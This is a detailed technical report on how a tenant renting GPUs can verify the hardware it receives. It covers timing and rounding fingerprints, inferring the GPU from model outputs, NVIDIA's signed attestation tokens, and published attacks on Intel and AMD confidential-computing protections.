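Tee and Happel's test always picks the nearest card on its list. If a host presents a card that nobody has enrolled, the test will still name one of the 24. A tenant asks a different question, namely whether today's card is the one from yesterday or some unknown replacement. Answering it requires a limit *θ*, so that the tenant accepts the card only if

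*D* ≤ *θ*.

A low limit on distance rejects the right card whenever a run is noisy, but a high one accepts similar cards. Tee and Happel's distances for the same card and for different cards are mostly well separated, though runs on one card occasionally vary a lot. Tee and Happel give no limit and no error rates for unknown cards. Their better-of-two rule keeps one noisy run from rejecting the right card, but here it would also give a wrong card two attempts. If a wrong card passes one run with probability *a*, it passes at least one of two independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)², or nearly 2*a* when *a* is small.

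The browser experiment shows that accuracy can fall sharply outside a laboratory. Laor and colleagues collected fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. In a test that resembled real use, with one enrolment session per device, the nearest match was the right device only 5.4% of the time. Ten sessions raised this to 9.2%. Guessing would have given 0.05%, so the fingerprint was informative but too unreliable to use alone. When the distance between two fingerprints was small enough, they almost certainly came from one device. Most pairs weren't that close, however, and Laor and colleagues warn that distance alone could link too many different devices. Data-centre cards are easier to fingerprint, since the tenant can use the whole GPU for as long as it likes.

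Enrolment is the other practical difficulty, because the verifier can't calculate what a given seed should produce and someone has to run that seed on the genuine card first. At eight runs of 2.9 seconds, each seed takes 23 seconds, so 1,000 single-use seeds would take almost six and a half hours per card. Tee and Happel propose enrolling cards before they are sold, which would need the cooperation of the manufacturer or a distributor.

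Without such a record, a tenant can only enrol the card on the first day of the rental and look for later changes. If the host supplied the wrong card from the start, its fingerprint will keep matching and the tenant will not detect the substitution. A match also does not prove that the evaluation ran on the enrolled card, because the host can run the race on that card and the model on another.

Tee and Happel didn't test whether the fingerprint survives months of use, a restart, transport or a change of temperature. The L40 measurements give some reason to doubt that it does. Alpay and Başaran trained a classifier to recognise individual SMs on an idle card, and it was right about 99% of the time. On the same card under load it was right only 8.5% of the time, although each SM's average delay had hardly changed. Training it on measurements under load brought its accuracy back up to 91.4%.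 An enrolment record may therefore need readings at several temperatures and loads.

It is also unknown whether a host could predict the race without the chip. The owner of an enrolled card can run the race with as many seeds as they like and fit a statistical model to the results. The prediction would only need to be closer than the limit *θ* and arrive in time. Tee and Happel name simulation as an open question and suggest keeping several fingerprint programs in reserve, so that an attacker who has learned one may face one they haven't learned.

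### Why chips round differently

Arithmetic offers a fingerprint that needs no enrolment, because the verifier can work out the right answer in advance. It depends on the fact that computers keep only a limited number of digits. Suppose that a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting from the left, it gets

1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000
1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which it again rounds to 1,000.

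If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets

4 + 4 = 8
1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

The exact answer is 1,008. A GPU keeps more digits, but it adds thousands of products to compute each number in a language model's layer, so the order of addition still affects the last digits.

Software decides part of the order of additions and the chip decides the rest. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes the part inside the tensor cores, which no program can change. When an A100 multiplies matrices in the BF16 format, a unit adds eight products to a running total in a single step. It lines all of them up with the largest and cuts off the digits that no longer fit. Other GPU generations add a different number of products or keep a different number of digits. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer,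 Möller and colleagues (2026) add 10,000 products, each equal to 0.0001, which should sum to exactly 1. An A100 returns about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

Cankaya ran one 7-billion-parameter model on seven GPUs with the same software and input, and measured how far the model's internal values differed between GPUs. A distance of zero means every bit was the same.

| | A100 | A40 | L40S | H100 and H200 |
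|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.526 |
| A40 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| L40S | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0 | 0.456 |
| H100 and H200 | 0.526 | 0.549 | 0.456 | 0 |

The first column and row cover the SXM and PCIe versions of the A100, and the last column and row cover the H200 and two versions of the H100. Arithmetic can therefore show that a supposed H100 is an A100. It can't distinguish an H100 from an H200, or an H100 NVL from an H100 PCIe, because their tensor cores round identically. Neither arithmetic nor the rounding pattern in the memory test by Monfared and colleagues can identify an individual card.

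### Inferring the GPU from a model's outputs

Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to a customer who buys access to a hosted model and never runs a program on the GPU. The customer sends requests and infers the hardware from the answers. The paper describes two methods for doing this.

In the first, the customer prepares an input that makes two kinds of hardware disagree. An image classifier gives a score to each possible label, and some images lie almost exactly between two labels. Let *F*(*X*) be the scores for an image *X* on one GPU and *F*′(*X*) the scores on another, and let *y* and *y*′ be the labels that the two GPUs choose. Zhang and colleagues change the image in small steps that increase

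ℒ(*F*(*X*), *y*′) + ℒ(*F*′(*X*), *y*)

where ℒ measures how badly the scores fit a label. This pushes each GPU away from the other's label until they disagree. The customer can then send the finished image to the provider and see which label comes back.

Such images separated an RTX 8000 from an A100 in most number formats, but not from an RTX 2080 Ti, which is from the same generation as the RTX 8000. The method didn't suit language models, because text consists of separate words and can't change in tiny steps, and because the search takes a lot of memory.

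The second method examines the scores a language model produces in response to ordinary requests. The customer asks the model for a series of random words and collects the 256 highest scores for each token. Each score is split into its sign, exponent and fraction, and a classifier learns which bit patterns are typical of which hardware. The method needs about 256 requests for each combination of hardware and software, and the provider has to reveal the scores as well as the text.

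In the white-box case, one of two that Zhang and colleagues distinguish, the customer knows which model the provider runs and can collect training examples for a classifier by running the model on each candidate GPU. The classifier always told an A100 from an A6000. A harder test had 18 combinations of three GPUs, two number formats and three programs for one step of the model. The classifier named the exact combination 83.9% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing, and all its errors involved the FP16 format. A wrong combination can still include the right GPU, so the accuracy for the GPU alone may be higher. On a rented server with a common serving program, the classifier told L40s from A40s 98.5% of the time.

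In the black-box case, the provider's model is secret, so the classifier must be trained on other models. Zhang and colleagues report results up to three times better than chance, but these experiments distinguish number formats rather than GPUs. For language models, accuracy over four formats ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. These results are weak evidence that anyone could identify the GPU behind a secret model.

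The follow-up method by Wimbauer and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. They use prompts where a tiny numerical difference can change a word, such as yes-or-no questions with nearly equal probabilities or requests to repeat a rare string of characters. They tested three small language models on 30 combinations of serving software and GPU, and the candidate GPUs were the H100, A100 and L4. The table gives the average accuracy in identifying the GPU. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one.

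| Temperature | Accuracy for the GPU | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 59% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 33% |

At temperature zero, the classifier identified the GPU and the software perfectly from 113 prompts, but each test system had the same configuration as one in the training data and gave the same answers, so the classifier only had to look them up. When the provider processed 256 requests at once and the training data had only smaller batches, accuracy for the GPU fell to between 68% and 97%, depending on the model. When the temperature differed between training and use, it was only 34% to 42%, close to guessing. A customer of a busy service controls neither the batch size nor the order of requests, and Ronan's experiments suggest that these can change as many answers as a change of GPU.

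A tenant who rents a whole GPU is in a better position, because it chooses the model, software and batch size. Cankaya found that when these are fixed, the outputs are usually identical to the last bit from run to run. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models, which add numbers in an order that varies by chance. The tenant can therefore run the same prompts on a card it trusts and check for an exact match, without a classifier. It should pick the prompts at random just before the test, so the host can't have stored the answers.

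A customer of a hosted model can do the same if the provider records the GPU, the software versions and the batch size for each request. Suppose that the provider secretly sends a fraction *p* of the requests to a cheaper card of a different generation. If the customer recomputes *k* randomly chosen answers, it finds at least one mismatch with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For *p* = 10%, recomputing 44 answers gives a 99% chance of catching the provider.

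### Hosts that alter the outputs

A dishonest provider could try to hide its GPU by adding noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest flipping random bits in the scores, and Wimbauer and colleagues suggest perturbing the model's parameters or inputs. Both papers present this as a defence for providers that want to keep their hardware private, but neither measures how much noise that would take. Noise makes the GPU harder to recognise, but it doesn't make an A100 look like an H100. A tenant who expects the same bits from every run would also notice it. A hosted service could more easily attribute the variation to batching, which normally changes its answers.

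Imitating another GPU is harder but possible. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one main part of a language model, it matched every intermediate value on an A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the other, it matched all 71 million values on an A100. The only mismatches came from very short inputs on the H100, where NVIDIA's library uses a secret calculation. Cankaya intends the program for auditors who want to check a provider without owning its hardware, but a provider without an H100 could also use it to reproduce an H100's results.

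A forger who imitates another chip's arithmetic would struggle to do it quickly. Cankaya's estimates imply that recomputing 3,200 long answers from a large model would take about 30 server processors a day. A GPU could do this faster, but it would have to replace its tensor cores' additions with ordinary instructions, which would slow it considerably. A tenant should therefore set a time limit for the arithmetic test as well, so that a cheaper card has to be both exact and fast. None of these papers tests a host that tries to imitate a different GPU within a time limit.

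A provider that owns a few H100s could recognise the test prompts and send only those to an H100, while a cheaper card answers everything else. The test prompts are unusual, since few customers ask for random words or for one sentence repeated a hundred times. Recomputing a random sample of the evaluation's own questions avoids this problem, because the provider doesn't know in advance which answers the customer will check.

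## Attestation signed by the chip

Timing and rounding patterns give a tenant only indirect evidence of which chip did the work, because they are side effects of the chip's design. NVIDIA's newer data-centre GPUs can also sign a description of themselves with a secret key. This attestation is part of confidential-computing mode, which NVIDIA introduced with Hopper, the H100's generation.

In a public-key signature scheme, the signer uses a secret private key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, so a host that controls all the software on a server can rename a cheap card but can't make it sign as an H100.

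NVIDIA has published only an outline of the scheme. Gu and colleagues worked out much of the rest by intercepting reports and certificates on an H100 server and comparing them with NVIDIA's driver code and patents. Some points are still unclear. For instance, NVIDIA named one security processor as performing attestation in a talk and a different one in its patents. Both are in the trusted part of the chip, so it makes no difference to a tenant which one is used.

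### From a fused key to a signed report

Every chip leaves the factory with its own device identity key in fuses that nobody can rewrite. According to Gu and colleagues, only one security processor inside the GPU can read this key.

When the GPU starts, secure boot begins with code in read-only memory. This code checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset.

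The GPU next derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from a fused secret and hashes of its firmware, and uses it to sign the reports. Different firmware produces a different attestation key, so a GPU that loaded an older version with a known weakness should be unable to sign with the newer version's key.

The verifier needs evidence that this key belongs to a genuine GPU. NVIDIA's scheme provides it through a chain of five certificates, each a signed statement about who owns a public key.

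| Certificate | Key it vouches for | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The attestation key, for the current firmware | GPU |
| Device identity | The identity key of this chip | GPU |
| Provisioner | The key with which NVIDIA signs device certificates | Driver |
| Model | Presumably NVIDIA's key for one chip design | Driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's top-level key, which signs its own certificate | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

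The substitution in the last row matters because a dishonest host could create all five certificates itself, including the root. The verifier detects this by checking the chain against its own copy of the root.

The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. In a sample result from Intel (2026), the GPU's certificates expire in the year 9999. With an expiry date that distant, NVIDIA would have to revoke a chip's certificate if someone extracted the chip's private key.

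If the chain is sound, the verifier requests a report and supplies a nonce. The report contains 64 measurement records, most of them hashes of firmware or configurations, and a data block identifying the driver and VBIOS versions. The chip signs the report and the nonce together with its attestation key.

A hash means nothing without a value to compare it with. NVIDIA publishes these values in reference manifests, one for each driver release and one for each VBIOS version, and signs them under a separate chain of certificates. Let *m*ᵢ be record number *i* in the report and *R*ᵢ the set of values that the manifests allow for it. The GPU passes if

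*m*ᵢ ∈ *R*ᵢ for every record *i* that a manifest covers.

The manifests list the records by number, with no description of what each one measures, so a tenant who finds a mismatch can't easily tell which part has changed.

A mismatch can also occur without tampering. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper cards by permanently switching off faulty memory channels with fuses, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers older than release 550.127.05 don't recognise the repair and reject these cards. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes another harmless mismatch, in record 9, that goes away only when the customer fully stops and restarts the virtual machine. In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, a user called lripoll96 reports it on rented H100s, sometimes after reboots that Google had started. A tenant should therefore fully stop and restart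 the machine and update the driver before accusing the host.

### Checking one rented H100

Suppose a tenant rents an H100 attached to a confidential virtual machine. The tenant generates a random 32-byte nonce (64 hexadecimal digits) on its own computer and sends it to the virtual machine. A program there passes the nonce to the GPU through the driver and collects the report and certificates.

The program can then send the nonce, the GPU's architecture, and the evidence with its certificates to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which requires all three according to NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3*. The service makes the checks described above and returns a token, a signed text with one overall result and a set of fields for each GPU.

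The table shows the main fields for one H100. The field names and the two example version numbers come from NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. The model string is from lripoll96's report on an H100, and the other values follow Intel's sample.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| eat_nonce | The tenant's 64 digits | The token answers this request |
| x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match | true | The GPU signed the same nonce |
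| x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain | valid, good | The certificates are sound and NVIDIA has not revoked them |
| x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match | true | The certificate and the report refer to the same firmware |
| x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified | true | The attestation key signed the report |
| hwmodel | GH100 A01 GSP BROM | Chip design |
| ueid | A number of 48 digits | Individual chip |
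| x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version | 550.90.07 | Driver release |
| x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version | 96.00.9F.00.01 | VBIOS version |
| measres | success | The measurements match the manifests |
| secboot | true | Secure boot is on |
| dbgstat | disabled | Debugging functions are off |

The tenant checks NVIDIA's signature on the token, then compares the nonce with the one it sent. It also has to read the individual fields after that, because the overall result is true for any genuine GPU with approved firmware, including one the tenant didn't order.

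To identify the GPU, the tenant should look at hwmodel rather than x-nvidia-gpu-arch-check. NVIDIA's documentation defines x-nvidia-gpu-arch-check as true when the architecture is Ampere (the A100's generation) or Hopper, but the field is also true in Intel's sample, which comes from Blackwell GPUs.

### What the signature covers

For the class claim, the token proves the chip design but not the product. No field names the product, and NVIDIA uses the GH100 design in both the H100 and the H200. The VBIOS version doesn't clearly separate the two either. NVIDIA's release notes list the same minimum version for both, 96.00.D9.00, with the last two digits left open, while the H20 and H800 have their own version numbers. A tenant who knew which final digits belong to which board might be able to tell an H100 from an H200.

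An unannounced H200 can therefore pass attestation as a GH100, so the tenant still has to check the memory size or speed.

The device claim has much better support, because the ueid identifies one chip and the identity certificate behind it depends on a key that software can't copy. If a tenant saves the ueid on the first day and finds the same one a week later in a token with a fresh nonce, the same chip signed both reports. As with the UUID, a tenant renting for the first time has no earlier value to compare.

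The attestation report only partly supports the state claim. It proves which firmware runs on the GPU but not which kernel driver runs on the server, although the token has a "driver version" field. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports that attestation still passed, to his surprise, after he modified the kernel part of the driver and loaded it. According to the reply, the driver carries firmware for the GPU's small internal processors. The GPU measures this firmware, the VBIOS and the fuses, but NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly.

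The processor's own attestation has to cover that gap. Google Cloud recommends turning on Secure Boot so that the virtual machine loads only GPU drivers signed by the maker of the Linux distribution.

| Property | Claim | Standing in NVIDIA's token |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Class | Proved |
| H100 or H200, SXM or PCIe | Class | Not named |
| Individual chip | Device | Proved |
| GPU firmware and VBIOS | State | Proved |
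| Kernel driver | State | Version reported, code unchecked |
| Memory size | Class | Absent |
| Clock speeds | State | Absent |
| Power limit | State | Absent |
| Partitioning | State | Absent |
| CUDA libraries | State | Absent |

The measurements partly depend on memory, as the rejected cards with repaired channels show. But newer drivers accept both repaired and unrepaired cards, so you can't tell from a pass whether a card was repaired or how many gigabytes of memory it has.

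Clock speeds and the power limit are ordinary settings that can change while the firmware stays the same. In normal mode, an administrator on the host can read and change the GPU's control registers over PCIe. Confidential-computing mode uses a firewall to restrict this access. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading an H100's entire 16 MB register area four bytes at a time, which took more than four million reads. With the mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't documented what these registers do, and the experiment only tried to read them, so it is unclear whether a host can still slow the card from outside.

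The token doesn't show whether a GPU is partitioned, but this matters less in the confidential modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, because they assign only whole GPUs to a virtual machine. A tenant in one of these modes shouldn't receive a seventh of an H100 identified as a whole one.

The CUDA libraries that do the arithmetic run on the server's processor as part of the tenant's software, so the GPU does not measure them. The processor's signed report can cover them instead. On Google Cloud's machines with Intel's confidential-computing technology, a tenant can add measurements of its programs and libraries to a register that the processor includes in this report. An evaluator who wants evidence of the exact library versions has to set this up.

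The tenant can also read the missing values through NVML inside the virtual machine. In confidential mode, the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU, so the host can't simply rewrite a reply as it could in a container. How far these readings can be trusted depends on the link between the virtual machine and the attested GPU.

Like other evidence, the token describes a single moment. NVIDIA writes that attestation is typically done once, at start-up. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) is a draft by a team from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA of a common format for joint results from the processor and the GPU on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Under the draft, a result holds only for the time of collection, and any later change of hardware requires a new attestation.

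NVIDIA's current token has no field for the GPU's confidential-computing mode. The draft would add a field for the purpose of the attestation, including how the GPU exchanges encrypted data with the processor. It would also list measurements for which the verifier found no reference value. In the draft's sample token, the GPU gets a favourable result even though its fuses and some of its firmware are on that list. The sample is only an illustration, but a tenant using the new format should read the list as well as the result.

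### Who does the checking

The choice of who runs the verification affects whom the tenant must trust. Every option relies on NVIDIA, which issues the certificates, publishes the manifests and decides which chips to revoke. If NVIDIA certified a false key, no verifier would detect it.

| Where the check runs | Whom the tenant trusts besides NVIDIA's certificates and manifests |
|---|---|
| In an ordinary rented machine | The host |
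| In a confidential virtual machine | The processor's maker, and the software in the virtual machine |
| On the tenant's own computer | Nobody else |
| NVIDIA's remote service | NVIDIA's service |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel's service, and normally NVIDIA's |

NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence Verification* recommends local checking only in a protected environment connected to the GPU, or in an attestation service that runs in a secure cloud. Elsewhere, an attacker with administrator rights on the host could make the verification program always report success.

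A tenant's own computer isn't on NVIDIA's list, but that attacker has no rights there. Google Cloud's tool can save the evidence to a file and verify it in a separate step, so the tenant could presumably copy the file to their own computer and verify it there. This seems the best choice for a tenant who wants to depend on as few parties as possible, though verification still requires fetching the manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA.

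The remote service is easier to use, and other people can check its result because NVIDIA signs the token. But the tenant has to accept NVIDIA's verdict on the raw report and can't verify anything while the service is down.

Intel's service, Trust Authority, also checks the server's processor. It verifies the processor's evidence itself, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and puts NVIDIA's result into its own signed token, so it doesn't check the GPU independently. If NVIDIA's service fails, Intel issues no token. Intel also offers a version that checks the GPU's evidence with its own verifier, but this still depends on NVIDIA for manifests and revocation data. Trust Authority can attest a GPU without the processor, though Intel says this isn't a complete confidential-computing solution.

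### Coverage in late 2026

Only some of the GPUs that people rent support signed attestation. The A100 is too old for it. On Hopper, a confidential virtual machine can use either one GPU or all eight in a server. For the eight-GPU setup, NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* also verifies the switches that connect the GPUs, because data passes between Hopper GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic and allows up to eight GPUs per virtual machine. For a single GPU, NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that the steps and token fields are the same as on Hopper.

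NVIDIA's release notes cover the H100, H200, H20, H800 and B200. Intel and its customers have validated the H100 and B200, and Intel's client software also accepts the H200 and B100.

Attestation requires both a supported GPU and a server processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, using either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization. Many rentals, including ordinary containers on a marketplace, don't meet this requirement even when the card is a genuine H100. A missing attestation is therefore not evidence of fraud unless the provider promised one.

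Google Cloud documents GPU attestation for its confidential virtual machines, and lripoll96's H100s ran on its TDX servers. The draft by Kostal and colleagues covers TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. Intel says it supports customers' own hardware and "certain" cloud providers, but does not name those providers.

NVIDIA's keys and manifests cover only NVIDIA's chips. AMD makes the server's processor in this scheme, but the scheme doesn't protect AMD's GPUs. A tenant who rents an AMD GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium accelerator would need a separate scheme from that chip's manufacturer.

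### A test on Google Cloud

The security company CENSUS tried the whole procedure on early-access Google Cloud machines with an Intel processor and an H100 GPU. Its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes a small program that runs inside the confidential virtual machine and responds to requests from a client outside it.

The client first sends a nonce. The program creates a new certificate for encrypted connections, and the processor signs a report containing the nonce and a hash of that certificate. The client checks the report against Intel's root certificate and compares the virtual machine's measurements with known values. It then opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the connection's certificate matches the hash in the report. Over this connection, the program attests the GPU and returns NVIDIA's token.

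In this design, the program, not the client, supplies the nonce for the GPU. The client can rely on that nonce only because the processor has already attested the machine running the program.

The main steps worked as expected, but other parts did not. Intel's combined check of processor and GPU failed on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS linked the two attestations by hand, as described. CENSUS also could not turn on MIG, the feature that divides a card, and did not find out why. Driver release 565, newer than the recommended 550, crashed the virtual machine's kernel, which makes it harder for an evaluator to repeat a result measured under a different driver.

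After each restart, the virtual machine also had to set the GPU to a "ready" state before it would accept work. CENSUS points out that this state doesn't appear in the attestation report. The state stops a tenant from starting too early by mistake, but it can't serve as proof for anyone else.

CENSUS raised two concerns about trust. First, Google lets tenants verify which firmware starts the virtual machine but does not provide its source code, so they cannot inspect it. Second, a client that accepts Intel's token without comparing it with the original report relies on Intel's service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found an apparently unintentional bug of this kind during the test and reported it to Intel. These results date from April 2025, so some of the faults may have been fixed since.

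### The speed cost of confidential-computing mode

Turning on this protection can change the speed that the tenant wants to measure. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without it on one server with eight B200s. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but they also report high ones.

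| Work on B200 GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, 8-billion-parameter model, standard serving software | 34% to 39% |
| One GPU, 72-billion-parameter model, modified software | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Eight GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| The same, answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Eight GPUs, training in BF16 | 10% to 13% |

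The GPU's arithmetic is almost as fast as before. The delay arises where data or commands leave one protected chip for another, because each crossing requires encryption. On a single GPU, sending a command takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. If generating one token for each user takes *n* commands, and each takes *δ* longer, the extra time is

*n* × *δ*.

In one test, a common serving program sent about 185 commands per step, so the formula gives an added delay of 185 × 12.25 μs ≈ 2.3 ms per step. The measured step time rose by the same amount, from 4.5 to 6.8 ms, and output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

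Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a whole step in advance and launching it with one command. In a synthetic test, that reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. The larger loss in the first row of the table also comes from waiting for copies. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. The modified software moves the copying to a separate worker, which removes the wait.

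Encrypted traffic between GPUs adds a delay that software can't remove. Most of this delay occurs during prompt processing, so the slowdown is greater when the answers are short.

If a tenant benchmarks a genuine B200 in confidential mode with standard software and compares the result with a published figure from normal mode, they could easily conclude that the provider supplied a slower card. The comparison is fair only if both runs used the same mode and serving software.

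The mode also interferes with measuring tools. NVIDIA restricts fine-grained timers and turns off performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. CUDA's usual timing function can return negative times, so Asad and Grunseid used total running time or a different clock on the GPU instead. They also recommend restarting the machine between runs. An early test without restarts showed a 16% loss on work that really lost 2%.

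Accuracy might change as well, though the paper doesn't test this. Some serving software times several versions of a calculation and keeps the fastest. If the timer is unreliable, the software may choose a different version than in normal mode, and that version may add numbers in a different order. Asad and Grunseid changed the timer in their software to improve speed, but an evaluator who needs identical answers also has a reason to change it.

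In confidential mode, the driver reserves an extra 700 MB of memory on a B200. If it reserves as much on an H100, a card with 80,995 MiB free in normal mode would have about 80,330 MiB free and would fail a preflight check requiring 80,500 MiB. The tenant would have to lower that limit before renting in confidential mode.

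## Whether signed attestation holds against a dishonest host

A signed report from a rented H100 is good evidence about an evaluation only if the signing key is still secret, the measurements are accurate, the evidence is fresh, and the chip that signed the report also ran the evaluation. If any of these conditions fails, the tenant can have a validly signed report and still be wrong about the hardware.

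The GPU can't guarantee all four on its own. It signs its measurements and the verifier's nonce, but the report doesn't identify the virtual machine that is using the GPU. Linking the two depends on the server's processor. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a working service that does this, summarising private messages on H100s attached to AMD processors. When the confidential virtual machine (CVM) starts, it fetches the GPU's signed report and compares it with NVIDIA's reference values. It also accepts only the VBIOS versions that Meta uses in its own data centres. If a check fails, the CVM shuts down. Otherwise, NVIDIA's driver opens an encrypted session for everything the CVM and the GPU exchange.

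A remote user of such a service checks the processor's report on the CVM's software and trusts that software to have checked the GPU. Anyone who can forge the processor's report can therefore also mislead the user about the GPU. Most of the recent attacks are on processors.

### Stolen processor keys

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, published in October 2025, that uses a device costing under $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such a device at about $170,000. The researchers used theirs to recover a key behind Intel's attestation from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign reports describing a protected CVM on a machine with no protection.

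The attacker needs physical access to the server and, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of the operating system's kernel. A host that owns its servers has both. Schneier reports that the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, says it takes 15.

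Chuang and colleagues also tested how a stolen Intel key affects GPU attestation, using two applications that rely on Intel's protection: a notebook server and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection, because the researchers presented an accurate report from a GPU that was in a different computer and wasn't doing the work. They didn't need to steal the GPU's key or alter its measurements.

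The published result for AMD's processors is narrower. The researchers extracted a key from a program inside an AMD CVM, so someone with physical access can read secrets there too, but they don't report forging AMD's attestation. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's design keeps its signing key in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach it.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), which covers the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, maintains Intel's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. An update probably couldn't fix the problem, because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, and Intel told the researchers that it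 can't change this on existing chips. In September 2026, Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

Manufacturers sometimes release fixes for attacks that they exclude from their threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns a different physical attack, on the security processor inside AMD's chips. AMD says this attack is outside its threat model but released firmware against it in December 2025 as an extra precaution.

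Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a large cloud company, where an attacker would have to get past guards and cameras to reach a server, but much less so for a marketplace of small owners. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a marketplace designed to work without trusting the machines' owners, though it assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's protections work correctly. Those owners have physical access to the machines, which Intel's guarantee does not cover.

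### Forged and incomplete measurements

The Fabricked attack, which became public in April 2026, needs no physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) assumes a host that controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware. AMD treats both as untrusted in its threat model, so its protection was supposed to withstand such a host. The researchers interfered with the processor while it set up that protection, then gained access to a CVM's memory and forged attestation reports. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* (Tom's Hardware) reports a success rate of 100%.

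Schlüter and colleagues reported this flaw in August 2025. AMD acknowledged it and fixed it in new firmware for its server processors, which it released before announcing the problem. SEV-SNP is AMD's current technology for CVMs. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the minimum firmware version, in hexadecimal, that a verifier should require.

| AMD server processor | Release of the fix | Minimum SNP version in the evidence |
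|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 2 December 2025 | 1D, with mitigation bit 4 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 15 December 2025 | 1C |
| EPYC 9005 | 26 November 2025 | 5 |

AMD's summary mentions only Zen 5 products, but the table also lists fixes for older processors, so a tenant on an EPYC 7003 should check the version too.

The host installs the firmware, so a dishonest host can leave the old version in place. The tenant can defend itself by rejecting any evidence below the minimum version, but it has to read the version from a reliable source. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a mistake of this kind in Meta's system, which trusted the version that the firmware reported about itself, even though compromised firmware can report a false one. The version in AMD's certificate is reliable because the chip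 derives its signing key partly from the firmware version, much as NVIDIA's GPUs do.

Within weeks, a second software-only attack, *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), forged attestation reports on two generations of AMD processors. AMD accepted it as in scope and issued an advisory in May 2026. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness in AMD's CVMs and concludes that their protection against tampering fails when the processor runs with SMT, a common setting that lets one core work on two tasks at once.

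These results don't show that Intel's processors are safer against software attacks. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study Intel's equivalent of the mechanism they attacked, but gave up because Intel doesn't document it.

Even a sound processor measures only part of what influences a CVM. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system before its launch, eight of them high-severity. In one, the CVM loaded configuration files after the processor had taken its measurements, so an insider at Meta could have added malicious code without changing the report. In an evaluation, a gap like this could let a false NVML run inside a CVM that still passes attestation. In another of the 28 problems, the measurements didn't cover tables that the host supplied to describe the server's hardware. Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The Ritual employee's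 post describes a similar gap at Google Cloud, which supplies such hardware tables without publishing signed reference values for them.

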